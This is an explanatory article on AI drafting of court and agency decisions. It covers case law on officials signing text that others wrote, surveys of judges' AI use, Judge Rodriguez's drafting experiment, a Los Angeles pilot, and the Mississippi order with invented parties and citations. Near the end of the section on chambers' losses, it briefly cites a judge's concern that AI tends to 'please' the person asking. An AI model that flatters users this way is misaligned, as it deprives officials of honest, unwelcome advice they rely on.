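# AI drafting of judicial and administrative decisions and its effect on official oversight

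## How decisions are drafted, reviewed and signed

AI drafting of official decisions means using software to do some of the reading and writing behind a court judgment or agency ruling. The software is now usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. It can summarise the papers in a case, find earlier rulings that seem relevant, and write reasons for a judge or civil servant to sign. Courts or agencies in Brazil, China, Pakistan, Britain, Canada and the United States have tried one or more of these uses. Much of the argument about these uses concerns oversight, meaning whether the person who signs still knows enough about the case to answer for the result.

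Judges and senior officials were signing text that other people wrote long before AI drafting software existed. The *signing official* is the judge or civil servant whose signature makes a decision binding and who is legally responsible for it. A *staff drafter* is the law clerk, judicial assistant, decision writer or caseworker who researches and writes a decision for someone else to sign. Both work from the *case file*, which contains the evidence, submissions and earlier orders on which the decision must be based.

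### From filing to signature

An invented case shows the usual division of labour. A landlord has won an eviction order, and the tenant wants to appeal because she says the notice to quit reached her too late. Her papers go first to the court's office, where staff register them, check the deadline and route the case to a judge. Most of this is clerical, but the tenant has no lawyer, so someone has to find her one good point, which may be on page nine of a long letter about damp. In London a judicial assistant, usually a recent graduate or junior lawyer, can do that job. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Assistants in the Court of Appeal (Civil Division)* describes assistants analysing appeal papers, doing legal research and working out the "shape and nature" of badly presented cases.

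The staff drafter then reads the file and writes a bench memo. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2018), a writing guide for clerks and interns, defines this as a document that prepares the judge for oral argument by presenting and analysing each side's arguments. One judicial assistant, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says the memo helps judges find their way around the file, distils the issues and saves preparation time. The assistant's judge would telephone on the morning of a hearing to ask for clarification and challenge the legal analysis. The UK Supreme Court also expects its assistants to attend hearings and discuss them with the Justices, according to its 2026–27 job description.

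Finding precedents is part of the same work. American law clerks generally research the law, review the record and verify the authorities that the parties cite, but their duties vary so much between judges that the job is best described as whatever the judge asks for (Sheppard, 2018). In the tenant's case, a clerk might find thirty earlier rulings on late notices and put four of them in the memo.

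After the hearing, the judge reaches a view, which the judge or someone else writes down. A court official may draft a short order. The Ministry of Justice's *Court Associate* job description includes producing a draft order at the end of each hearing for the judge to approve. Some judges write their own full judgments, while others tell a clerk the outcome and the main reasons and then edit the clerk's draft. A clerk checks the citations and proofreads, and the judge signs.

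Agencies follow a similar process, with more cases and less formality. A caseworker gathers the documents, may interview the applicant, and writes a recommendation or a full decision, which a more senior official signs. In some systems, the signing official is a kind of judge. At the US Social Security Administration, for example, staff write many of the disability decisions that its judges issue.

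Judges delegate drafting because they are short of time. Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant* quotes *SEC v. Rogers*, a 1986 federal appeal in which the judges observed that trial judges with heavy caseloads often have to rely on findings of fact prepared by the winning side. The trial judge in that case had checked and corrected the findings carefully, but nearly three years after hearing the evidence. Appellate judges have more help and rely on it. Molloy, writing about judges and their clerks, cites work by Gulati and Posner reporting that most appellate judges think the days of judges doing all their own research and writing are over.

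Drafting by clerks has open defenders. Molloy points to an essay by David Lat that likens the judge to a chief executive, with clerks drafting and judges editing so that the judge's scarce hours go into deciding. Molloy takes a condition from John Kester, that the clerk's work should assist a decision process that is truly the judge's own, not run separately from it. Mark Herrmann, a corporate litigator, doubts that appeal courts always meet this condition, because several judges on a panel may rely on one bench memo by one young and inexperienced clerk. He would have each judge's chambers prepare its own memo, even if that raised each clerk's load from two memos a month to seven. His concern is independence, since judges who start from the same memo are likely to share its errors. The same would hold for judges who used the same AI tool.

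### The choices inside a draft

A drafter can influence a case without deciding it, by choosing which fact comes first, which argument gets a full answer and which a footnote, and which precedent to treat as governing and which as exceptions. The wording of the question also matters. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018) advises clerks that they can frame an issue on appeal as whether the trial court "correctly" or "incorrectly" did something. A reader may safely infer the recommendation from the adverb, which the guide considers appropriate because the memo will end with a recommendation anyway. In a tenant's case, "Did the trial court correctly find that the notice was in time?" and "Did the trial court err by ignoring the date of delivery?" can describe the same dispute, but the first will probably lead a judge to look for support for the ruling and the second to look for a mistake.

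In *Invisible Judgments*, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, uses the term "micro-judgments" for the choices that precede a ruling: which filing to read first, how to organise the record, what happened in what order, which facts deserve most attention and which authority is closest. Each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see, so that when the judge sits down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened". In her example, a clerk preparing a bench memo frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authorities, and the judge accepts some or all of it without stopping at each choice. Asked afterwards to reconstruct every micro-judgment behind a ruling, Dominguez Braswell could outline the process but could not list them.

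Her view of AI follows from this. When a judge asks a current tool to analyse an issue, it handles the chronology, framing, research and outline in a few seconds and returns a polished answer that hides the choices made along the way. She considers this far more dangerous than invented citations, which get most of the attention. She doesn't oppose the technology, but she wants tools that stop at the choices most likely to change the result. Such a tool could ask the judge to frame the issue before showing the parties' versions, record the judge's first instinct and bring it back at the end, or flag a fact that the judge is assuming and the record may not support.

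She argues from experience and does not present her argument as a finding. It was published by the institute of a company that sells legal software. Her own improvised checkpoints, built from prompts and standing instructions, work "imperfectly and inconsistently", and she concedes that a bad checkpoint might harden a judge's first instinct or leave the judge falsely confident of having overcome it. The description of the bench memo does not depend on the proposal, though, and it fits what the guides for clerks teach.

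### Reading the draft and reading the file

Drafters make many choices, so it matters how the signing official checks them. *Draft-only review* means reading the draft for sense and style without opening the case file. *File review* means checking the draft against the case file and the cited sources.

Suppose the judge in the tenant's case receives a draft that dismisses the appeal. The draft gives the notice period as 28 days in one paragraph and 14 in another. It says the landlord posted the notice on 3 March, but the landlord's statement gives the date as 13 March. It attributes a sentence to a 2011 appeal ruling that does not contain it. It also omits a delivery receipt, on page 61 of the file, showing that the notice arrived on 20 March.

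Draft-only review will catch the clash between 28 and 14 days, since both numbers are on the page, but probably nothing else. A wrong date can look plausible, as can a made-up quotation in good legal prose. A judge who knows this area of law well might find the 2011 quotation odd and look it up, but checking it is already part of a file review.

In file review, a reviewer who opens the landlord's statement and the 2011 ruling will find the wrong date and the false quotation. But the draft never mentions the receipt on page 61, so a reviewer can check every citation and still miss it. To find it, someone has to start from the file, or at least from the tenant's own submissions, and look for what the draft left out. That takes nearly as long as the reading the judge delegated.

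If an AI tool wrote the draft, the false quotation is a *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, which is a party, fact, quotation or precedent that the tool has invented. The missing receipt is an *omission*, a relevant fact, argument or precedent left out of a summary, list or draft. Fabrications make the news because anyone with a law library can expose them afterwards. Only someone who knows the file can spot an omission, and the person who knows it best is often the losing party.

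Two biases make both harder to catch. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what it leaves out. A judge with this bias leaves the file closed. *Anchoring* is the tendency to let a first answer, here a finished draft, influence later judgment. An anchored judge may read the file diligently, but with the draft's answer already in mind, so that the receipt on page 61 looks like a detail to explain away.

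Dominguez Braswell cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected their decisions, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. She concludes from this research that judges can sometimes correct for a bias they know about, but that a general awareness of it is not enough. These results make it plausible that drafts anchor judges too, but they do not measure that effect, and an irrelevant number is a much simpler anchor than twelve pages of reasoned prose. Later experiments have tested human review of machine output more directly.

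### The law on signing another person's text

In June 1933 the U.S. Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and that all he knew of the case came from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out the allegation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court restored it. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," so if the allegation was true, the agents had not had the "full hearing" the statute required.

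Hughes required the officer who made the findings to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them, but the Secretary did not have to hear it in person. An examiner could take the evidence, "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, and argument could be in writing. Hughes's reason for the requirement matters for every later case about borrowed text. Courts treat an official's findings of fact as close to conclusive because they assume the official has addressed the evidence and reached those findings conscientiously. If nobody with the power to decide has done that, the deference is not justified.

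The case went back for trial, and the Secretary testified. His account, as retold in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), is an unusually frank description of how a busy official signs decisions. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of statistics, all gathered before he took office. He "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He took home and read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, held several conferences with staff, changed a few rates and signed 180 findings that the Bureau of Animal Industry had written. He said the order represented his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

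The Court threw out the order, mainly because the Bureau had acted as prosecutor in the case, had discussed its draft privately with the Secretary and had never shown it to the agents. The justices were willing to assume that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough. But when they refused to rehear the case five weeks later, they said the fault was that he had not made the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and they leave it unclear how much of a 10,000-page record the person who decides must "hear".

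The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941) made it harder to question officials about how they reach their decisions. The Secretary of Agriculture had issued a new order, on which more than half a million dollars in disputed fees depended, and the agents' lawyers had questioned him at length in court about how he studied the record and consulted his subordinates. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have been questioned this way. Examining a judge like this would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and an official doing similar work deserved the same respect. Frankfurter also defended the Secretary's handling of the enormous record by acknowledging that judges do much the same in similar situations.

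The two rulings together require a signing official to consider the evidence, but ordinarily prevent the losing party from asking whether the official did so. There are good reasons for this limit, since without it every losing party would question the judge about how the case was decided. But evidence that an official skipped the review then has to come from somewhere else, usually the text of the decision.

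In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), one of the rulings collected in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a federal appeals court reviewed the findings of a trial judge who had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief. He had kept its spelling mistakes and its references to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in his decision. He had also made about 94 changes, which made the appeal judges certain that he had at least read the brief. Corrected typing errors and deleted sentences are evidence that he reviewed the draft, but they don't show whether he went back to the testimony.

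The leading authority on judges borrowing from a lawyer's draft is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run a city's recreation programme, and she sued when the job went to a younger man. After a trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding that the city had turned her down because of her sex. He gave his main reasons and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings based on them. The city objected in detail, her lawyer replied, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's version. An appeal court examined the findings with special suspicion because they had begun as a lawyer's draft, and it reversed the decision.

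The Supreme Court restored her victory. It had criticised judges for copying findings written by the winning side, and it recognised that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it treated even findings copied word for word as the trial judge's own, which an appeal court may overturn only for clear error. The appeal judges must have a "definite and firm conviction" that there was a mistake, and they must let a plausible account of the evidence stand even if they would have weighed it differently. So when a judge signs findings that someone else wrote, appeal courts give them the full deference that Hughes had justified by the official's own work on the evidence.

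The sequence in *Anderson* is now called *outcome-first drafting*. The official decides before any draft exists, and the drafter only supplies the reasons. This prevents the drafter from steering a result that the judge has already announced, but critics answer that writing is part of deciding. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), also in LLRX's collection, the highest court of Massachusetts explained that judges must make findings partly because having to set out their reasoning as they decide improves the decision. Reasons that a lawyer writes afterwards cannot improve it. A judge who tries to write "the notice was in time" may realize that they need a date, look for it, and find the receipt.

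Other courts have limited this borrowing. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeal court accepted that judges may adopt a party's findings of fact but would not condone a judge signing a party's proposed opinion almost verbatim, because an opinion is the litigants' proof that the judge worked through their arguments. Canada's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Cojocaru* (2013), treating judicial copying as a long-standing and acceptable practice unless it would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not consider the facts, the arguments and the issues.

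These judges were considering human drafters, so their reasoning applies only partly to language models. A language model has no client, so the concern about a partisan author mostly disappears. The objection in *Cormier* still applies in full, since a judge who signs generated reasons has skipped the writing just as a judge who signs a lawyer's has. *Morgan* allowed the Secretary to rely on "competent subordinates", people he could call in and question about a record they had read. A judge can question a language model too, but its answer is more generated text, which also needs checking.

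### Summarising, sorting and drafting

AI tools are now offered for three of the jobs in the tenant's case. One is summarising the file, as a chronology, a digest of the testimony or something close to a bench memo. An American judge wrote in Judicature about trying generative AI on a civil rights case with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript, a record half the length of the Secretary's.

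They also sort incoming cases by type or urgency and precedents by relevance. *Relevance ranking* orders documents by how well they seem to match a question, and in practice people read only the top few. The clerk who picked four rulings out of thirty also narrowed the selection, but had looked at all thirty.

AI tools draft documents ranging from one-page orders to full sets of reasons, either before or after the official has decided. The official who signs may not know that a tool was used. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 2025 that an intern's use of generative AI was behind a flawed opinion from his court that June. Neals has since banned his staff from using generative AI for research or drafting.

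## Clerks' work done by AI in American judges' chambers

Most federal judges have not gone as far as Neals. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) found that 20.4% of the judges surveyed formally prohibited AI in chambers, while a third permitted it. The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, randomly sampled 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, in proportion to the size of each group. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 and got 112 replies (22.3%), only six of them from appeal judges. Daniel Linna believes the study is the first of federal judges' AI use to have a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

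### What "used AI" covers

The main question began "How frequently do you use the following AI tools" and listed twelve products, from ChatGPT to the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database. For each, judges chose daily, weekly, monthly, rarely or never. Just over 60% of judges used at least one of the tools in their judicial work: 22.4% daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. Westlaw's AI features had the most users (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

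The 60% therefore includes judges who hardly ever open a chatbot. Of the 110 judges who answered a later question about specific tasks, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", phrases that the questionnaire did not explain. Half said they did not use AI in their work, though fifteen of these had already reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these fifteen forgot or use the tools very little. The researchers also chose not to define AI, so some judges may think of Westlaw's AI features as search.

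The figures for law clerks are less reliable because judges answered on their behalf. About 40% of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, 45% said that nobody else there used it, and several said they didn't know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their clerks' AI use than to report use that didn't happen. Nearly a quarter of judges had no official policy, and the other judges' policies are hard to classify as simply allowing or banning AI. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use Westlaw's version for research, while another who encourages AI forbids using it to write any part of an order.

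The survey had 112 replies, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to reply, or those who use it may have preferred to keep quiet. One co-author, Judge Xavier Rodriguez, is a prominent advocate of judicial AI, although only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw answers. The survey is also a year old. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on a panel of judges that a legal software company hosted this autumn. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard said there that many more judges now wanted to learn to use AI. Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, said he now reviews his clerks' drafts far more critically because the clerks are using AI. The survey's figure of two judges in 110 probably understates AI drafting today, and it did not count drafts that clerks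 had produced with AI and handed in as their own.

### Rodriguez's routine and experiment

Rodriguez, who wrote the Judicature article about the 5,000-page trial transcript, is a federal trial judge in San Antonio. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how he uses AI. Before a hearing, he gives the court filings to an AI tool, which returns a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims. He says the timeline would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour. He may then ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.

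When one side asks Rodriguez to decide a case without a trial, the evidence can run to volumes of deposition transcripts, and he uploads all of it to the AI tool. He told Wu that in an age discrimination case he would ask the tool to find any statements that appear discriminatory. If he knows the area of law very well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling after he has decided the case. According to Bloomberg Government, his staff must get his approval for new tools, run AI output through Microsoft Word's editing features and check it in the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis.

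These rules protect well against fabricated law. A judge with two decades on the bench will often notice a wrong legal test, and a database search will expose a case that doesn't exist. The rules protect less well against omissions, such as a discriminatory remark on page 300 of a deposition that the tool missed. Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and the tool is "just an extra set of eyes". How true that is in a given case depends on how much of the evidence he also reads.

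Rodriguez (2025) wrote in *Judging AI* that he did not use generative AI to draft orders for filing and would not do so for the time being. By April 2026, he had told a reporter that he sometimes did.

The article describes an experiment based on a seven-week trial over S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. Rodriguez and his staff had taken ten months to produce about 130 pages of findings of fact and conclusions of law. When they began drafting, they uploaded about a thousand case documents, including the testimony, exhibits, briefs and his earlier orders, to Merlin, a search tool for lawyers, to find the passages they needed. Rodriguez asked Merlin to draft its own findings only after he had published his. He never uploaded the published ruling, so the tool could not draw on it. Merlin uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model fetches documents and then writes its answer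 from them. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced.

The AI drafts were twelve and ten pages long and dealt with one part of the case, a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots, which the plaintiffs said violated their freedom of speech. Press accounts compared the drafts with the 130 pages as if they covered the same material.

For the first draft, Rodriguez asked for a full legal opinion on that claim. The model wrote 1,685 summaries of the uploaded material and composed a twelve-page draft from them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and parties with no stake in this claim, some of whom had already left the case. The draft listed general ways an organisation can show that it has the right to sue, but did not determine which plaintiffs had done so. It applied the same strict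 constitutional test as Rodriguez, but he suspects this was luck, because the plaintiffs had argued for that test and had filed more briefs than the defendants.

He then rewrote the prompt, asking only for facts, naming the parties to cover and setting out the topics under headings. The new draft impressed him. It gave specific and accurate examples of groups that had cancelled candidate forums or cut back canvassing, and noted that a state official could not say how close a canvasser had to be for a conversation to count as "in-person". Another witness feared that offering a volunteer coffee might count as payment.

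The improvement came largely from what Rodriguez already knew. By then he had spent ten months on the case and had decided it, and he acknowledges that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. In one instruction, he asked for "factual conclusions showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the plaintiffs' speech. The draft therefore shows that the tool could find support for a conclusion the judge had already reached, but not whether it could have weighed the evidence on both sides. Rodriguez also does not compare the ten pages line by line with his own findings to see what they omitted.

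A smaller test in the same article does allow that comparison. Rodriguez asked an intern and Merlin to summarise how voters in Texas can vote from their cars. Merlin answered in seconds, with citations to several witnesses. The intern, who had only one witness's testimony from one day, took much longer. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and thought it would have been more useful to paste into an opinion. The intern wrote that the process can take more than 45 minutes, and that anyone helping the voter must sign an oath under S.B. 1, the law at issue. Merlin's summary contains neither fact, cites none of the transcript pages the intern used, and instead includes a paragraph on drive-through voting. A judge relying on it would not learn about the oath, even if every sentence in it were correct. This is a single example, and the two had different instructions, so it does not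 show how often such omissions happen.

Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that the court could check an AI draft and issue a ruling in two months instead of 10. That is his estimate; nobody has produced a complete ruling of this kind with AI and timed it, and the 10 months included the reading that taught him what to ask for. If the estimate is roughly right, voters and campaigners would have had an answer more than half a year earlier.

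An appeal court later reversed Rodriguez's ruling on the canvassing restriction, as the Washington Examiner's *Texas's ban on ballot harvesting upheld by appeals court* (2026) reports. Since people had written the ruling, the reversal is no evidence against AI drafting. But Judge Edith Jones added a footnote about a newspaper interview in which Rodriguez had described using AI on a Texas election case. She conceded that it was "uncertain" whether he meant this case, and warned against letting the public think that judges outsource their judgment. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, replies that the interview made clear that Rodriguez ran his experiment after he had ruled. Rodriguez's own article gives the same order for the drafting test, but it also describes his chambers using Merlin to find evidence while they wrote the ruling. Because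 he had published his method, an outsider could check the footnote's insinuation, which most litigants could not do for their own judge.

### Goddard's chambers and the Los Angeles pilot

Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI to build case timelines and to summarise transcripts before settlement conferences. In technical cases she gives it the briefs and asks what questions a judge should put to the parties. "Some of it is junk, right?" she told the ABA Journal, but she finds that deciding which suggestions are junk helps her think. She told Bloomberg that she also uses AI for first drafts of some orders.

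Her limits mostly concern privacy and fabrication. She warns judges not to upload confidential documents and tells them to check whether a tool's maker will train models on what they type. Before an order leaves chambers, she and her clerks run it through AI to look for invented cases. This check addresses the kind of error that led Neals and Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, to withdraw rulings in 2025, but like any citation check, it does not catch omissions. Her written guidelines are partly for externs, law students working briefly in chambers, who may have learned to write with AI and assume that judges don't mind.

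Rodriguez and Goddard chose their own tools, but in Los Angeles the court bought one for its judges. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the county's Superior Court began testing Learned Hand in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. The product, from a start-up of the same name, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys, the court's staff drafters, use it mainly to research law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. California judges often show these provisional decisions to the parties before a hearing. The tool can work from samples of a judge's own writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

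A tentative ruling lets the losing side point out what the draft missed while the judge can still change it, so it is a fairly safe place to try AI drafting. But the court requires disclosure only when AI has written the entire document, so a lawyer may not know to look for AI errors. The court would not tell CalMatters whether litigants know about the tests. A spokesperson said the judges were testing the tool only on motions they had already decided, though the contract permits its use in live cases.

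The contract also allows for expansion into criminal cases, including motions to suppress evidence. One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously, said colleagues had suggested at a lunch that the tool might one day write tentative decisions on prisoners' claims of racial bias. The judge feared that courts would treat the tool's analysis as a starting point and "get stuck" to it. The court says it has no such plans. It will review the pilot every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis, but has not explained how. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it has published no results. Nearby Riverside County is more cautious. It pays $10,000 for the tool, which seven attorneys use mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings.

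### What early adopters told interviewers

Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, co-wrote a study based on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, the interviews lasted an hour each and took place in October and November 2025. The Center ran the project with the research institute of Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw. The researchers picked early adopters, so all 13 judges were using generative AI, and the study doesn't show how common any practice is. It does show how enthusiasts set their own limits.

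Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that most of the judges it describes used AI only for low-risk jobs such as planning training or drafting speeches. Some used it to summarise filings or suggest questions for oral argument. Those who had tried drafting opinions with it did so only after deciding the case themselves. Several compared the software to an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Many had seen it invent a case or misdescribe a real one. Several had stopped using it for legal research because checking everything took up any time it saved.

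Checking every source takes up much of the time that AI saves on research, so a judge who still saves that time has probably checked less. Summaries with links to the record may offer a better trade-off between speed and checking, since one click takes the reader to the testimony that the tool relied on.

### The case for an AI clerk

Judges who favour these tools usually begin with their caseloads. One respondent to the Northwestern survey had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court that is testing AI tools, told Wu that filings keep rising and that starting from a draft is always faster than starting from nothing. In *Judges On AI*, Albright makes the same argument from a federal court in Texas, saying that if software organises the papers, the judge has more time for the issues the parties dispute.

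Many judges also have little help. If a judge with two clerks has AI write a chronology, a clerk may no longer read the underlying documents, but that loss doesn't arise for a judge with no clerk. One survey respondent, who worked alone in chambers, wanted AI inside Westlaw or Lexis because they trusted those services to find real cases. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told CalMatters that hiring could never keep up with the coming growth in cases, and that every judge and staff attorney needed an AI clerk. Klapper has a commercial interest in this claim, but court budgets give it some support.

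Rodriguez also argues that banning AI won't protect anyone from lazy or overworked judges, because they can already copy the winning side's brief. The judge in *Andre v. Bendix* did nearly that in the 1980s. If the realistic alternative to an AI draft is a partisan lawyer's draft, the AI draft may well be fairer.

AI most plausibly serves as an extra reader when chambers use it after doing their own work. Rodriguez's chambers use a program called Clearbrief to check how well the cited sources support each sentence of a finished draft. Even a survey respondent who was "very concerned" about AI thought it might be useful for proposing other legal conclusions once chambers had reached an answer. Used this way, AI does not replace anyone's reading and cannot anchor the first decision. However, the savings that judges describe come mostly from using AI at the start of the work.

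### What chambers may lose

A clerk who spends 45 minutes writing a chronology learns the file. If software produces the chronology in seconds, the judge has the same document but may have no clerk who remembers the details of the file. The evidence for this loss is indirect. Rodriguez could see that most of the first AI draft was irrelevant because he and his staff already knew the case thoroughly. Another judge told Jaitley and colleagues that a fellow judge's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. Someone who had read only the summary might not have noticed the error. That account is second-hand, and no one has measured how much less of the file judges and clerks read once they have these tools.

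Judges also do less of the reading themselves when they delegate to human staff. One judge who responded to a survey worries that editing an employee's work may mean missing nuance the judge would have caught by doing the work alone, and thinks AI multiplies that risk.

Clerks also argue with their judges. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, notes that judges often ask for a clerk's view before sentencing, and that AI could serve as a sounding board too. AI will argue the other side if a judge asks, but a good clerk may do so without being asked, and may still disagree the next morning. One of the surveyed judges mentioned AI's inclination to "please" the person asking, which would make it a poor source of unwelcome advice. Herrmann's worry about several judges relying on one memo is also relevant, since Learned Hand says trial courts in ten states use its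 product. These concerns are plausible, but the Northwestern questionnaire had no question about how often clerks change a judge's mind, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline.

Judges talk most about training. One respondent noted that today's undergraduates, as of 2025, will be law clerks in 2030. Another said that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep their critical thinking. A judge in Cyphert's study called the danger "cognitive atrophy". Others feared that AI would take work from clerks and recent graduates, who learn by summarising depositions and drafting routine papers.

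The survey supports the first step of this argument, since about two in five judges said others in their chambers already used AI for legal research, a core part of a clerk's training. It is unknown whether those clerks become worse lawyers. CalMatters cites a 2025 MIT study that linked AI use to weaker critical thinking and lower brain activity, but its subjects were writing essays, not learning to be lawyers. The concern about jobs is also still a prediction. The Los Angeles judges in the pilot still have their research attorneys, who use the tool alongside them, and in Epps's chambers the clerks' use of AI has so far given the judge more to check.

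## The Mississippi restraining order drafted with an AI tool

Henry Wingate's chambers in Jackson, Mississippi, also had a routine for checking drafts, but in July 2025 he issued an AI-assisted order that listed as plaintiffs eleven parties who had never sued. The case is unusually well documented because a copy of the faulty order survives, Wingate later explained in writing how it came about, and an appeals court dealt with the consequences in October 2026.

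The dispute was over House Bill 1193, a state law passed in April 2025 against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. The law bans eight "divisive concepts" and any course that promotes ideas such as "gender theory", and the state can withhold money from institutions that don't comply. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law was too vague for people to know what they could still teach. They asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that usually lasts at most 28 days, followed by a preliminary injunction to block the law until the case ended. Judge Wingate heard both sides on the restraining order on 24 June, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The case is now called *Jackson Federation of Teachers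 v. Fitch*, after Lynn Fitch, the state's attorney general.

### The order of 20 July

Wingate granted the restraining order on Sunday, 20 July. By the state's account, quoted in Law & Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'*, eleven of the twelve plaintiffs named in the order had never been part of the case. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University among them. Groups like these might well have sued over such a law, so the list looked plausible. The order also named two defendants whom nobody had sued, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education.

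The order also attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It relied on sworn statements from four people, but the case file contained no statements from them. It said that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, and that Jackson State had told its faculty not to discuss gender theory or systemic racism. The attorney general's office found no support for either claim in the complaint or the evidence.

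These errors affected the reasoning. To get a restraining order, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The cancelled programmes were evidence of harm, and a court can hardly judge whether a law is vague without getting its words right. The Associated Press (2025) reported the next day that Wingate had cited effects the law was already having, and gave the supposed instruction to Jackson State's faculty as its example. Someone reading only the order could not have known the claim was unsupported.

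### The replacement and the missing original

Corder (2025) reports in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* that lawyers on both sides noticed the errors. On 22 July, after consulting the plaintiffs, who did not object, the state asked Wingate to correct the errors. It did not ask him to lift the restraining order.

Wingate replaced the order the next day. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although he had signed and dated it on 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The court's notice to the lawyers attributed the problem to "clerical errors referencing improper parties and factual allegations", according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders about AI. The court removed the original from the docket, the public list of filings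 in the case.

The replacement order still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a 1974 ruling by a federal appeals court. The state's motion had listed four kinds of error but not an invented precedent, and whoever revised the order may have just worked through that list. Journalists at Mississippi Today questioned the citation within days, and on 30 July the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy repeated the point in *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025).

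The state then asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket beside the new version and to explain what had happened. Mississippi Today's *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* reports that the state expected an appeal and said the appeal judges would need a complete record. The state also pointed out that the press had already repeated the false passages, and that the public record would be hard to correct once the order containing them was gone.

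Wingate refused on 1 August, writing in his ruling that "No further explanation is warranted," as the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports. He relied on a federal rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and noted that neither side had asked him to change the result.

The best argument in Wingate's favour is that the corrected order reached the same outcome and his later ruling rested on real evidence. On 5 and 6 August he heard a sociology professor, a doctoral student and a law professor testify for the plaintiffs. The state called no witnesses. On 18 August he found the three witnesses credible and granted a statewide preliminary injunction.

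In the injunction, Wingate wrote that he "generally incorporates by reference" the analysis in the July restraining order, and he reaffirmed his earlier holding on whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. He mentioned that he had revised and corrected the earlier order but did not explain what had been wrong with it. The injunction, which had no fixed end date, therefore relied on reasoning that began in an AI-assisted draft. Wingate has acknowledged the use of AI only in the July order, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to write the injunction.

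### Wingate's explanation

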